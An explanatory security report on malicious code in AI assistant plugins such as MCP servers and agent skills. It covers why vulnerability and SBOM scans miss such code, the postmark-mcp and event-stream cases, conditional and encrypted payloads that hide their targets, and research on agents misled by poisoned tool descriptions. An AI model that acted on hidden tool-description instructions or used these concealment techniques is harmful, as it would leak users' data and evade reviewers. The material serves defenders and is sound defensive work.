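# Malicious code in AI tool plugins that vulnerability scanning does not report

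## What is an AI tool plugin, and how can an attacker get code into one?

An AI tool plugin is third-party software, or a set of written instructions, that gives an AI assistant or agent a new ability. (An agent carries out a task in several steps and acts along the way, for instance by editing files or sending messages.) A language model on its own only produces text, so developers connect it to programs that can do things like query a company's database or send an email. Many of those programs come from strangers. For example, an independent developer writes a connector for an email service and publishes it, and other people install it with one command.

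An attacker who publishes a plugin, or gains control of one, can write harmful behaviour straight into it without having to find a flaw in anybody's software. Security teams commonly vet third-party software by looking up its components in databases of known vulnerabilities, and a deliberately harmful plugin may have no entry there.

The two main kinds of plugin are MCP servers and agent skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An agent skill is a folder that an agent loads when a task matches the skill. The folder contains written instructions in a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts. MCP is now very widespread. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer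 kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Download counts include repeated automated installs, so they are a poor guide to the number of users.

### One request, from the user to the plugin and back

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes between a host, a server and a client. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the plugin. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. The protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tool calls, gives an example of a weather plugin. Suppose a user has installed a similar plugin and asks whether to take an umbrella in New York.

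1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list, and each entry gives a name ("get_weather"), a description in plain language and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. This tool takes one, a location.
2. The host merges the lists from all connected servers and makes the result available to the model.
3. The model reads the user's question, picks a tool and produces a call, which consists of the tool's name and the argument "New York".
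4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs the code behind "get_weather". That code can contact a weather service. It can also do anything else that its permissions allow.
6. The server returns a result, in this case a line of text with the temperature and conditions, and the client hands it to the model, which writes the answer.

One sentence from the user can set off many such calls. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of a travel assistant that turns a prompt of a few words into separate steps for location, visa rules and flights.

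The model receives the plugin's name, description, schema and result in steps 1 and 6, but never its code. The plugin's publisher controls all of that text, and no step in the protocol checks it against the code. A client can check that a result has the form the server specified, such as a number for the temperature and a string for the conditions, but the code can return a correctly formed result and also copy a file to somebody else's computer.

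The user can't see much of what a tool does either. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications let a person refuse a tool call and show the arguments before sending them, but even an application that does both shows the user only what goes into the tool. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that many applications also don't display tool descriptions by default. This is a separate danger, because a hostile publisher can put instructions to the model in a tool's description or result and misuse the model without any harmful code.

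Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, the code receives the arguments, the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's name with each request. The sample call in the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), for example, comes from an application called "my-app", version 1.0. The same code therefore runs repeatedly with different inputs, and harmful code can wait for particular ones before it acts.

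### Whose permissions the code has

An MCP server's access depends largely on where it runs. A local server is a program that the user downloads and the host starts on the user's own machine. Errico and colleagues point out that it runs with the user's full permissions, so it can read the user's files, use the network, and read environment variables (settings where developers often keep passwords and access keys). It can do this during installation and every time it starts. When they wrote in November 2025, Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and similar applications did not run local servers in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) by default. A non-technical user who connects an assistant to Slack this way may not realize that they are running a stranger's program under their own account.

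One proposal, the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, would require clients to show the exact installation command and get the user's consent before running it. This would stop silent installs, but the user would learn little about the package that the command fetches.

A remote server runs on the publisher's machines or on a platform the publisher rents. The error-tracking company Sentry, for example, runs its official MCP server on its own platform. Such a server has the publisher's permissions there and cannot access the user's disk by itself, but it receives every argument the model sends and any account access the user grants. That account access can be broad for both local and remote servers. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server give its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which may include reading and writing across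 private and public code repositories.

The model handles an agent skill differently. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical skill file as a header with a name and a description, followed by workflow instructions, often with scripts for the agent to run before it starts the task. When the agent judges the skill relevant, it loads the instructions and treats them as authoritative. The model therefore reads the instructions, but it can run a bundled script without reading the script first. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill labelled as a calculator whose calculation script opened a connection that let an attacker control the user's machine.

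Skills run on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and so do local MCP servers. Liu and colleagues contrast skills with MCP, whose code they describe as running on separately administered servers, but that description fits only remote MCP servers.

A package is a versioned bundle of code that developers publish on a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A local MCP server is very often a package. A dependency is another package that the first one needs, and the installer fetches it automatically. Once loaded, a dependency normally runs inside the plugin's process with the plugin's permissions, so anyone who can publish a new version of it may be able to run code as the user. Publishers can also ship a server as a container image, which packs a program together with the files it needs so that it can run in partial isolation from the rest of the machine. What the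 container can access depends on how it is started, and it does not protect the user's home folder or access keys if the person starting it passes them in. Errico and colleagues recommend giving the container a file system that is read-only by default, a short list of allowed network addresses and none of the machine's own credentials.

### A vulnerability and malicious code are different things

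A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that lets somebody make a program do what its author did not intend. It causes harm only if someone else finds and exploits it. For example, MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, accepted unverified input, so an attacker could send it a crafted message and run code on the machine. The developers fixed this in version 0.14.1.

The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-49596. Each CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one disclosed vulnerability, and much of software security relies on these records. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Software composition analysis (SCA) identifies the third-party components in software and looks them up in databases of known problems. Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol MCP understanding security risks and controls* calls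 for SCA in the build process of every MCP server.

Malicious code does what its author meant it to do. A bug in an email plugin might let an outsider read the user's messages, but a malicious email plugin is working correctly when it sends its author a copy of each one. The author doesn't have to break into anything, because the user installed the plugin, gave it access to the mailbox and asked the assistant to use it. Liu and colleagues point out that malicious skills also have their privileges from the start, so the attacker can skip the exploitation stage. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes, among the attacks on local servers, a harmful payload that an attacker distributes inside the server itself.

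A user should update a vulnerable plugin but has to remove a malicious one, because an update may have introduced the malicious code. The user also has to replace any password or key the malicious plugin could have read.

It can be hard to tell whether code is malicious, because that depends on intent, which does not appear in the code. A script that reads environment variables may be loading its ordinary configuration or stealing keys. Liu and colleagues therefore count a skill as malicious only if it shows a harmful behaviour, such as credential theft or hidden functions, and its implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than a mistake. Two of the researchers made that judgement by hand after watching the suspect skills run. The 632 "vulnerabilities" they report in the confirmed malicious skills are instances of attack techniques, not flaws of the kind that receive a CVE.

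### The routes in

An attacker can get harmful code into a plugin, or get a harmful plugin to users, in five main ways.

- An attacker publishes a package under a name that looks official; when Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no MCP server of its own, yet PyPI carried two unofficial packages with names that suggested one.
- A publisher wins users with a harmless plugin and adds the harmful code in a later update, a pattern that security researchers call a rug pull.
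- An attacker steals an honest publisher's password or access token and releases a new version under the genuine name.
- An attacker plants the code in a dependency, so that the plugin's own source stays clean.
- The operator of a remote server, or an intruder, changes the program on the publisher's own machines, and users get the new behaviour at their next call.

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, add tampered installers to these routes and attribute them to the lack of central distribution. For a defender, the routes differ in whether they deliver anything that someone could examine. If the server is local, a look-alike package, a bad update and a poisoned dependency all put files on the user's machine. A change on the publisher's machines puts no files there, and Errico and colleagues note that outsiders cannot inspect the logic of a remote server.

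Approving an MCP server once gives little protection against later changes to it. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to data without a new request for consent. The protocol says a server should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. However, a server has no need to send this notice if its code changes while the tool names and descriptions stay the same, and a dishonest server can omit the notice in any case.

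### What registries check before they list a plugin

Errico and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, required publishers only to prove that they owned a GitHub repository or a domain, with no code review or malware scan. The rule is still much the same. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry is in preview and stores only metadata: a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. Publishers prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain, which determines the first part of the server's name. In an example from the Model Context Protocol publishing instructions, someone logged in as the GitHub user "alice" can publish "io.github.alice/weather-server" but cannot publish under another user's name.

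The registry also checks that the listing and the software belong together. The Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires a container image to carry a label that matches the server's name in the listing. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* records a vulnerability in this check. Registry versions before 1.7.9 skipped it whenever the site hosting the image was refusing requests because of heavy traffic, so a publisher could claim an image that belonged to someone else. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) says that for other package types the registry treated a failed lookup as an error and stopped.

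These checks establish who published a listing and make it harder to pose as the owner of a known domain, but an attacker can still open an account and put a familiar product name in the second half of the server's name. The Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* forbid malware and false claims of affiliation but do not provide a test for either. Verifying ownership also doesn't help when the owner is the attacker or has lost control of the account. Errico and colleagues worry that a listing in an official registry will look like an endorsement, and that concern seems right given how little the listing requires.

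The MCP Registry leaves code scanning to package hosts such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, and to the marketplaces that build on its data. Its maintainers mostly act after a server is listed. Under the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, and they advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They do not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities, so the policy treats vulnerabilities differently from malicious code. According to the Model Context Protocol registry FAQ, publishers cannot change a version's metadata after publishing it and must create a new entry for an update. For a remote server, however, the metadata is little more than an address, and the program at that address can change without any change to the entry.

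Some catalogues further down the chain do more. Docker ties each MCP server it builds for its own catalogue to a specific version of the source code, has AI agents review incoming changes, and labels entries so that developers can tell verified publishers from community contributors.

Attackers can get a skill listed even more easily. No AI agent vendor ran an official central registry of skills in January 2026, when Liu and colleagues collected their data. The two large community sites they studied, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, listed skills they found by crawling public code repositories, without vetting them or requiring authors to submit them.

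## Why does an SCA or SBOM scan pass a malicious plugin?

An SCA scan looks up components in databases of reported problems and does not analyze what their code does. A malicious plugin therefore passes if nobody has reported it yet, if the report is in a database that the scanner does not use, or if the scanner did not list the part that contains the harmful code.

### What a scanner does

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers customer emails. The assistant uses an email plugin from npm, and the company packs everything into a container image. A scan of that image goes roughly as follows.

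1. The scanner looks for files that list packages. A manifest is a file in which developers name the packages they need, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file records the exact versions that the package manager chose. A container image consists of layers, each with the files that one build step added, so the scanner unpacks the layers and looks for installed packages there too.
2. It writes an inventory with the name and version of each component and often a hash, which is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash. This inventory can serve as the SBOM.
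3. It looks up each component in one or more databases. A typical record there names a package, its ecosystem (such as npm or PyPI) and the affected versions.
4. It reports the matches.

An alert appears only if the scanner listed the component and the database had a record for that version at the time of the scan. If either condition fails, the company gets no alert, just as it would for a harmless component. Some scanners read source code or compiled files, but only to identify the components in them.

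The SBOM and the database also have to use the same name for a package. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested five SBOM generators and got three different names for the same Java package. A lookup under the wrong name can fail even when the right record exists.

### What an SBOM entry contains

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* is the current official baseline for SBOMs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with 17 partner agencies on 29 July 2026, replacing a US government list from 2021. Of its 17 data fields, nine describe the SBOM document itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight describe each component.

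| Component field | What it records | What changes when a publisher adds harmful code in an update |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name the producer gave the component | Nothing |
| Producer | Who created the component | Nothing |
| Version | The producer's label for this release | A new number, as with any update |
| Identifiers | Keys for finding the component in databases | The version number, if the key includes it |
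| Hash value | The string computed from the executable file | A new value, as with any update |
| Hash algorithm | The method for computing the hash | Nothing |
| Licence | The terms of use | Nothing |
| Dependency relationship | Which component needs which | Nothing, unless the code arrives in a new dependency |

None of these fields records what a package does, such as opening network connections, reading access keys or adding a recipient to every email.

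The hash and the SBOM author's signature are both new since 2021. They help against tampering because a recipient can check that the file is the one on the list and that nobody has altered the list. But if the publisher put the harmful code in the official release, the hash in the SBOM is the hash of the malicious file, and the check succeeds. A dishonest publisher could also sign a list that leaves out the component with the payload, and CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM as outside the scope of the minimum elements. CISA suggests that organizations use source repositories or tools that analyse compiled files to find missing components.

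### When malicious code can get a CVE

Many scanners rely heavily on CVE records, and the rules for these records exclude a lot of malware. The CVE Program authorizes organizations such as software vendors, open-source projects and security researchers to assign CVE identifiers. These organizations must follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

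The CVE program's rule 4.1.7 forbids organizations that assign CVEs to treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.8, they may assign a CVE, but don't have to, for products "that have been modified to become malicious". The rule gives backdoors, trojan horses and similar supply-chain compromises as examples. The policy dates from at least 2024. *The CVE program's new rules*, by the security company Semgrep, quotes the same two sentences from that year's version.

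It is not always clear which rule covers a malicious plugin. A look-alike package written from the start to steal access keys seems to fall under the ban, although the rule does not define "general purpose". The exception fits well if an attacker steals an honest publisher's account or poisons a dependency. It arguably also fits a rug pull, where the publisher adds the harmful code, because it does not depend on who modified the product. Under the rules, an organization that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning a CVE. It also must not decide solely on the type of technology, so it can't refuse just because the product is an AI plugin.

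Organizations do use the exception. The backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils received a CVE in 2024. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software weaknesses, also has a class, CWE-506, for products containing code that appears malicious. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL) runs a public vulnerability database, and its *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 555 records in that class.

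One of those records shows a limit of matching by version. In October 2026, a supply-chain compromise affected Rank Math SEO PRO, an extension for WordPress websites. Only some copies of version 3.0.123 contained the malware, and customers downloaded or updated to those copies during a period of about eleven hours. The record appeared just under four days after that period began. A lookup by version would flag every copy of 3.0.123, including the clean ones, and a user would need something like the hash to identify the infected copies.

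A CVE record can also come too late to help. CIRCL's *CWE-506* includes CVE-2017-20201, a record for two releases of the cleaning program CCleaner that contained malicious code. The record has a 2017 number but dates from October 2025.

Assigning a CVE also takes time. For a problem that is already public, the most appropriate organization has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't respond, a supervising body has to decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, must get another organization to assign the CVE within another 72 hours. The process could take about six days after disclosure, and somebody has to find the malware before it can be disclosed.

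### The lookup for postmark-mcp

The npm package postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, is a real example. Its malicious versions secretly sent a copy of each email to an outside domain. The security company Snyk published *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) on 26 September, the day of disclosure. Snyk advises anyone who has used the package since the middle of that month to assume exposure. The entry lists the class as CWE-506 and the CVE as "not available".

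A company that installed version 1.0.16 on 20 September and scanned its software every night would have received six clean reports, from 20 to 25 September, while the plugin was copying its emails. The reports could be clean even if the SBOM listed the right package, version and hash, because there was no record for step 3 to find.

On 26 September, a scanner with Snyk's data could now match the package, but one that matched only CVE identifiers would still have reported nothing. CWE-506 doesn't help such a scanner, because it is a class that could include thousands of unrelated products and doesn't identify any of them.

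Rule 4.1.8 would arguably have permitted a CVE here, since Snyk describes the package as modified and starts the affected range at version 1.0.16. But a CVE issued on the day of disclosure would not have changed the first six reports.

### Advisories for malicious packages

Snyk's entry is a malicious-package advisory, which records that a particular package or version is malware and doesn't need a CVE. OSV.dev, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, publishes a dataset of malicious packages. The Open Source Security Foundation also maintains a public collection, and GitHub's advisory database has a category for malware.

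Palo Alto Networks' *Malicious packages* describes how one commercial product uses OSV's data. The scanner generates an SBOM, then compares each component, including dependencies of dependencies, with the data by package name, ecosystem and, where available, affected versions. The product reports each match as a critical issue, separate from ordinary vulnerabilities. A customer can also set a policy that blocks a malicious package when a developer proposes to add it to the code. If OSV withdraws an advisory, for instance because it was a mistake, the product no longer treats the package as malicious.

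Malware often lacks a CVE, but an SCA scanner that includes malicious-package data can still detect a malicious package if somebody has reported it and the data lists it. Palo Alto Networks notes that traditional vulnerability scanning often misses malicious packages, so a buyer needs to check whether a given scanner includes this data.

By default, the product warns the user if its copy of the dataset is more than 20 minutes out of date. This limits the delay between OSV publishing an advisory and the customer's next scan, but not how long the malware circulates before anyone writes the advisory.

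SBOMs are most useful after disclosure. CISA points out that an organization with SBOMs can check them for an affected component, and so respond much faster than one without. According to Reichmann and colleagues, a patch for the 2021 Log4Shell vulnerability was available after 16 days, but organizations then had the harder job of finding the products and systems that needed it. On 26 September, a company with good SBOMs could have found the systems affected by postmark-mcp and started following Snyk's advice to uninstall the package, replace any credentials sent through it and search the email logs.

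A company would also have needed to keep its old SBOMs. If a team had used version 1.0.16 of the plugin for a week and then removed it, the current SBOM would not list the plugin, even though the emails had already left the company.

### Components that a scanner does not list

An advisory can produce an alert only if the affected component is in the inventory. Reichmann and colleagues tested how complete these inventories are. They wrote two small packages that only printed their own name and version, and added them to test projects in several ways. For some tests they also used a standard system library. Each project printed a list of the components it had loaded, so they knew what a correct SBOM should contain.

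One study ran five widely used open-source tools (cdxgen, Syft, Trivy, ORT and Microsoft's sbom-tool) with default settings on 45 tests in Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C, for 225 runs. The tools did well when a component came through a package manager and mostly badly otherwise.

| How the component entered the program | Which tools listed it |
|---|---|
| Through a package manager | All five in most tests |
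| As a source file copied into the project | None |
| As a whole package copied into the dependency folder, without a manifest entry | All five in Go, none in PHP |
| Linked into the program during the build | cdxgen and Syft in Java, none in Rust or C |
| As a C system library called from another language | None |
| As a plugin that the program loaded while running | All five in Go, only cdxgen and Syft in Java |

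The researchers conclude that the tools "almost entirely miss" components that enter during the build or at runtime. The good results for Go are weaker evidence than they appear, because Go programs depend so heavily on files listing their packages that the researchers question whether these components really arrived outside a package manager. For Java, standard metadata inside the program archives helps the tools.

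Scans can also miss packages installed through a package manager. By default, Syft and Trivy leave out Python packages if the developer has not specified an exact version. Reichmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 46% of Python's commonly used requirements files list explicit versions. Some tools also produce an SBOM with no components when they cannot find the files they need, which an inattentive user may mistake for a clean result. In some of these cases, ORT stopped with an error instead, which is less convenient but harder to misread.

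These results probably understate what the tools can do, because some have optional settings that find more components. For example, cdxgen has a mode that examines source code. ORT can run a Python package's setup script to work out its dependencies, a security risk noted in ORT's documentation. Scanning a suspect package this way could run the attacker's code on the scanning machine.

The study did not test JavaScript, the language of npm packages such as postmark-mcp, or cover container environments, so it gives no detection rate for MCP servers. It does show that common SBOM tools depend on package-manager files. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) similarly describes SBOM tools as extremely dependent on package managers. It found five tools that made SBOMs during the build and only one that made them from the running program.

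A local MCP server can easily be missing from the inventory, even if it is an ordinary npm or PyPI package. Many users add one by giving their AI application a start command that fetches the package. There may be no software project, and so no manifest for a scanner to read. The malicious-package detection that Palo Alto Networks describes requires the customer to connect at least one code repository, so it could miss a plugin that an employee adds to a desktop assistant. An SBOM from the assistant's vendor is unlikely to help, since the vendor can't know which plugins each customer will install.

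There is also no agreement on whether such plugins belong in an SBOM. On Reichmann and colleagues' reading, code that a program loads while running counts as a component under the definition from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, but not under the one in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Two suppliers following different official definitions could therefore disagree about whether to list the same plugin.

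### Skills, tool descriptions and remote servers

An agent skill is harder to look up than a package because a user can copy it from a code repository, and it may have no package name or version in any registry. The closest case tested in the study by Reichmann and colleagues is the copied source file, which none of the five tools listed. Scanners could miss a script inside a skill in the same way.

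SCA and SBOM scans are even less suited to checking a skill's instructions, which are plain text. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. That makes sense for a user manual but not for a SKILL.md file, because an agent acts on the file's text. An organization could still record a hash of each skill folder to detect later changes. But the hash would not show whether the original text was harmful, and a database organized by package name would have nothing to match it with.

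An ordinary SBOM lists a server's packages but not the tool descriptions the server presents to the model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious server can use hidden instructions in these descriptions to extract sensitive data.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) suggests how much this omission matters. Hao and Tan attacked agents based on four models in simulated email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if an automatic check found a harmful outcome, such as sensitive data reaching the attacker, and a log of the agent's tool calls linked that outcome to the attack. Attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs using manipulated tool descriptions or schemas, 34.5% using a malicious MCP server, and 38.7% using instructions hidden in images. The overall success rate was 31.9% across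 2,579 completed runs. These rates are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because they come from the researchers' own scenarios, but they show that text outside an SBOM can cause harm.

When a plugin uses a remote server, the user's inventory can list the server's address but not the packages running there. The publisher could supply an SBOM, and CISA says its minimum elements for SBOMs apply to online services too. But CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that sending a new SBOM for every change may overwhelm both publisher and user, and it leaves possible additional fields for such services to future work. Even a prompt and complete SBOM would only be the publisher's own account of what is running, and the user has no copy of the deployed code to compare it with.

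### An inventory that includes what tools can do

Hao and Tan propose a broader inventory for MCP servers, the Semantic MCP-BOM. Besides the component's identity, it records each tool's name, description and input schema. It marks high-risk arguments, such as an email's recipient, and notes whether a tool reads protected data or can send data elsewhere. It also lists the server's input checks, its support for audit logs and, optionally, evidence from runs.

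For an email server, an ordinary SBOM would list something like the package name, version and dependencies. The Semantic MCP-BOM would add that the server has a tool for sending messages and that nothing on the server restricts who receives them. A reviewer could then see, before anyone reports a problem, that the plugin could leak data.

The researchers tested the proposal on six common mistakes by developers:

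- a tool description that contains rules for the agent, such as an instruction to always send something to a certain address
- a schema that accepts any value for a risky argument
- output from one tool that passes unchecked into another
- text in an image that influences a later tool call
- missing audit logs
- a server that does not validate risky inputs.

The checker could detect four of these mistakes from the inventory's static fields, which describe the server without running it. Its F1 score on them was 0.727. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of findings that are correct. A checker would get this score if it found about 73% of the mistakes and about 73% of its findings were correct. Detecting the other two mistakes, unchecked transfers between tools and the influence of images, required a record of what happened during a run.

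Hao and Tan then compared the original servers with versions they had made more secure. Findings fell from 27 to 16. On the researchers' own scales, coverage of security controls rose from 0.173 to 0.697 and remaining risk fell from 15.31 to 6.09. The inventory can evidently reflect improvements made by a developer who wants a safer server.

But these tests measured mistakes by developers, and the F1 score is not a detection rate for malware. A malicious publisher can write a clear description, a strict schema and working audit logs, then add a line that copies every email, and the server might still score well. A log of the MCP messages might not reveal the copying either, because it records the request and the server's answer, not everything the code does in between. Someone could catch it by running the server with a test mailbox and checking all outgoing mail, but that detection would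 come from watching the plugin run.

The proposal is more promising for detecting changes that the server shows to the model. An organization could save an inventory when it approves a server, make another after an update, and compare the two to find a new tool, a rewritten description or a new argument. The comparison would miss an update that changed only the code behind a tool, because those fields would stay the same.

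### What still passes before anyone reports it

Even if a company lists all its local plugins, records their tool descriptions and uses malicious-package advisories that are never more than 20 minutes old, a new malicious release will pass the scan until somebody discovers and reports it. That took over a week for postmark-mcp, going by Snyk's dates. An attacker can also publish the same code under a different name, and a lookup by name will miss the new package until it has its own advisory.

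After a remote server is reported as malicious, a company can check whether it ever connected to the server's address, but it cannot tell from its SBOM whether the server was running the malicious code on those days.

Somebody therefore has to find the malware before it has a database record, either by examining the code, possibly with a specialized scanner, or by noticing what it does. A payload that runs at every call is easier to notice. For example, if it copies every email, the unexpected copies can show up in any user's mail logs. If the payload runs only on certain machines or for certain inputs, most users see nothing unusual, and the package may go without a record for much longer.

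## How can malicious code wait for particular runtime parameters?

A conditional payload is harmful code that runs only when a certain condition is met. The plugin still does its advertised job every time. For example, an email plugin could send every message normally but also copy a message to the attacker if the recipient works at one particular bank. Someone who sent a hundred messages to other people would not see anything wrong.

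The test is a predicate P(x, e), a function that returns true or false. Here x is the request and e is everything else the code can read at that moment, such as the machine's settings, the time or a message from outside. The plugin always computes its normal result f(x), and it runs the payload only if P(x, e) is true. Ordinary software often uses tests like this, for example to choose a different folder on Windows than on Linux, or to renew a certificate after a certain date. A condition is therefore weak evidence of malice, and a reviewer has to check what the code does when the condition is met.

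### Four points at which harmful code can run

1. Installation. Package managers can run a script while they install a package, so the harm may occur even if nobody ever uses the plugin.
2. Start-up or import. The code runs when the AI application launches the server, or when another program loads the package, before any tool call.
3. Every tool call. The code runs whenever somebody uses the tool. The email plugin postmark-mcp, which copied each message, worked this way.
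4. Selected tool calls or hosts. The code gets control at every call or every start, but the payload runs only if a condition holds.

A report that malicious code ran "at runtime" does not specify whether it runs at every call or only at selected calls. The difference matters to a defender because monitoring one call with a test account can expose a payload that runs at every call but may reveal nothing about one that waits for a condition.

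An attacker can also add conditions to an installation script or start-up code, and can chain several that apply at different times and on different machines. Attackers did this in two of the best-documented cases.

### What the code can test

Most documented examples come from ordinary software packages. In 2018, an attacker took over event-stream, a JavaScript package. In 2024, someone planted a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils. In 2025, a security company reported nine packages for Microsoft's .NET platform that sabotaged the programs using them. For a laboratory study, *BadSkill*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) built agent skills that act maliciously only under certain conditions.

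| What the code tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool arguments | BadSkill: a chosen combination of ordinary parameter values |
| Environment variables | event-stream: the description of the application that loaded it |
| Host or process identity | XZ Utils: a Linux machine and a process with the name of the SSH server |
| Date or elapsed time | .NET packages: dates in 2027 and 2028, or a delay of 30 to 90 minutes |
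| Count of uses | XZ Utils: the second call to one of its start-up functions |
| Data the program handles | event-stream: a wallet with more than 100 Bitcoin |
| Remote signal | XZ Utils: a command that matches the attacker's key |
| Chance | .NET packages: about one operation in five |

The count in XZ Utils started the backdoor at the right moment and caused no real delay. An attacker could use a larger count to make a plugin act harmlessly for its first few hundred uses.

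All of these tests could work in an AI tool plugin, since a local MCP server can read environment variables and the clock like any other program. Tool arguments are especially convenient for an attacker who publishes the plugin, because the publisher writes the input schema and so knows in advance which fields will arrive and in what form, however the user phrases the request.

The condition can also be in the weights of a model that comes with the plugin, in the written instructions of a skill, or on a remote server, rather than in the program's code.

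### event-stream: a payload for one application

event-stream was a very popular package on npm. As Wayne recounts in *Stamping on Eventstream*, its maintainer, Dominic Tarr, handed it over in 2018 to a user called right9ctrl, who had offered to look after it. On 9 September, the new maintainer released version 3.3.6 with an added dependency called flatmap-stream. The harmful code was in version 0.1.1 of that dependency. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) describes how it worked.

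1. When a developer runs an application's scripts, npm puts the application's description into an environment variable. The malicious code read this description and used it as a key to decrypt data from a file disguised as test material.
2. The right key was the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. With any other description, the decryption failed and nothing further happened.
3. When a Copay developer ran one of the scripts that build a release, the decrypted code wrote more code into a file that the build then packed into the wallet app.
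4. On a customer's device, the new code checked the balance. If it exceeded 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, the code sent the account data and private keys to the attacker's server.

The three conditions thus applied on two sets of machines. A Copay developer could have watched a workstation closely and seen no theft, because the theft happened later on customers' phones and computers. Most customers would have seen nothing either, since few people keep that much Bitcoin in a wallet app. Copay first said that no affected build had reached the public, but then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

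Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* gives the key as "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet". Snyk estimates that people downloaded the malicious package millions of times and executed it many millions more times, almost always without effect. exploitDog's *Malicious Package in flatmap-stream* (2020), a copy of a GitHub advisory, notes that a related application, copay-dash, had the same description, so the payload would probably have worked there too.

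The package stayed on npm for 78 days, until 26 November. According to Wayne, it was discovered because somebody noticed that the malicious code called an outdated encryption function, not because money had been stolen. Security Affairs names Ayrton Sparling, a computer science student, as the person who reported the code on GitHub. Sparling could see that the package decrypted and ran something, but wrote in the report, which Node Weekly reproduced, "I still don't even know what this does". In its initial advisory, quoted by eWeek, npm said it had no further information about the encrypted payload and advised anyone with the package to respond as if an attacker had compromised their system. Another GitHub user then worked out that the target was Copay.

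Reading the project's public source would not have helped much, because the extra code in flatmap-stream appeared only in the minified file, a compressed version that computers run and people seldom read. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* points out that npm did not require an uploaded package to match its public repository.

Scanners could report flatmap-stream once npm had issued its advisory. Microsoft's *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* identifies the advisory as number 737, dated 26 November 2018, and npm told users to check their projects with its audit command. The package apparently never received a CVE number. exploitDog's copy of GitHub's advisory, which has a publication date of September 2020, lists none, so a scanner that matched only CVE identifiers could have missed flatmap-stream, as with postmark-mcp.

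### Why nobody can read an encrypted payload without its key

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) described this kind of encryption twenty years before event-stream. Its "agents" are programs that move between computers, unrelated to language models. One intended use was searching a patent database without revealing the inventor's idea to the database's owner. Riordan and Schneier also foresaw malicious uses, including a virus with special instructions that could run only inside one company's network.

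If a program contains an ordinary condition, such as "when the machine has this name, send these files", anyone who reads the code learns both the target and the harm. Riordan and Schneier's method removes both from the code with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Here, H is the one-way function and N is a value that exists in the target's environment, such as the name of an internal machine.

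The attacker computes a key K = H(N) and encrypts the instructions with it. The program carries the encrypted instructions and a check value M = H(K), but neither N nor K. On each machine, it reads the local value, applies H twice and compares the result with M. If they match, applying H once to the local value gives the key. Otherwise, the program cannot decrypt the instructions.

An analyst with a copy of the program has M and the encrypted data, but would have to reverse H to get K from M. Running the program on the wrong machine doesn't help. Neither does changing the comparison so that it always succeeds, because the program would then try to decrypt with the wrong key. This is the main difference from an ordinary "if" statement, which an analyst can bypass by editing it. The malicious code in event-stream used a simpler form, with the application's description itself as the key.

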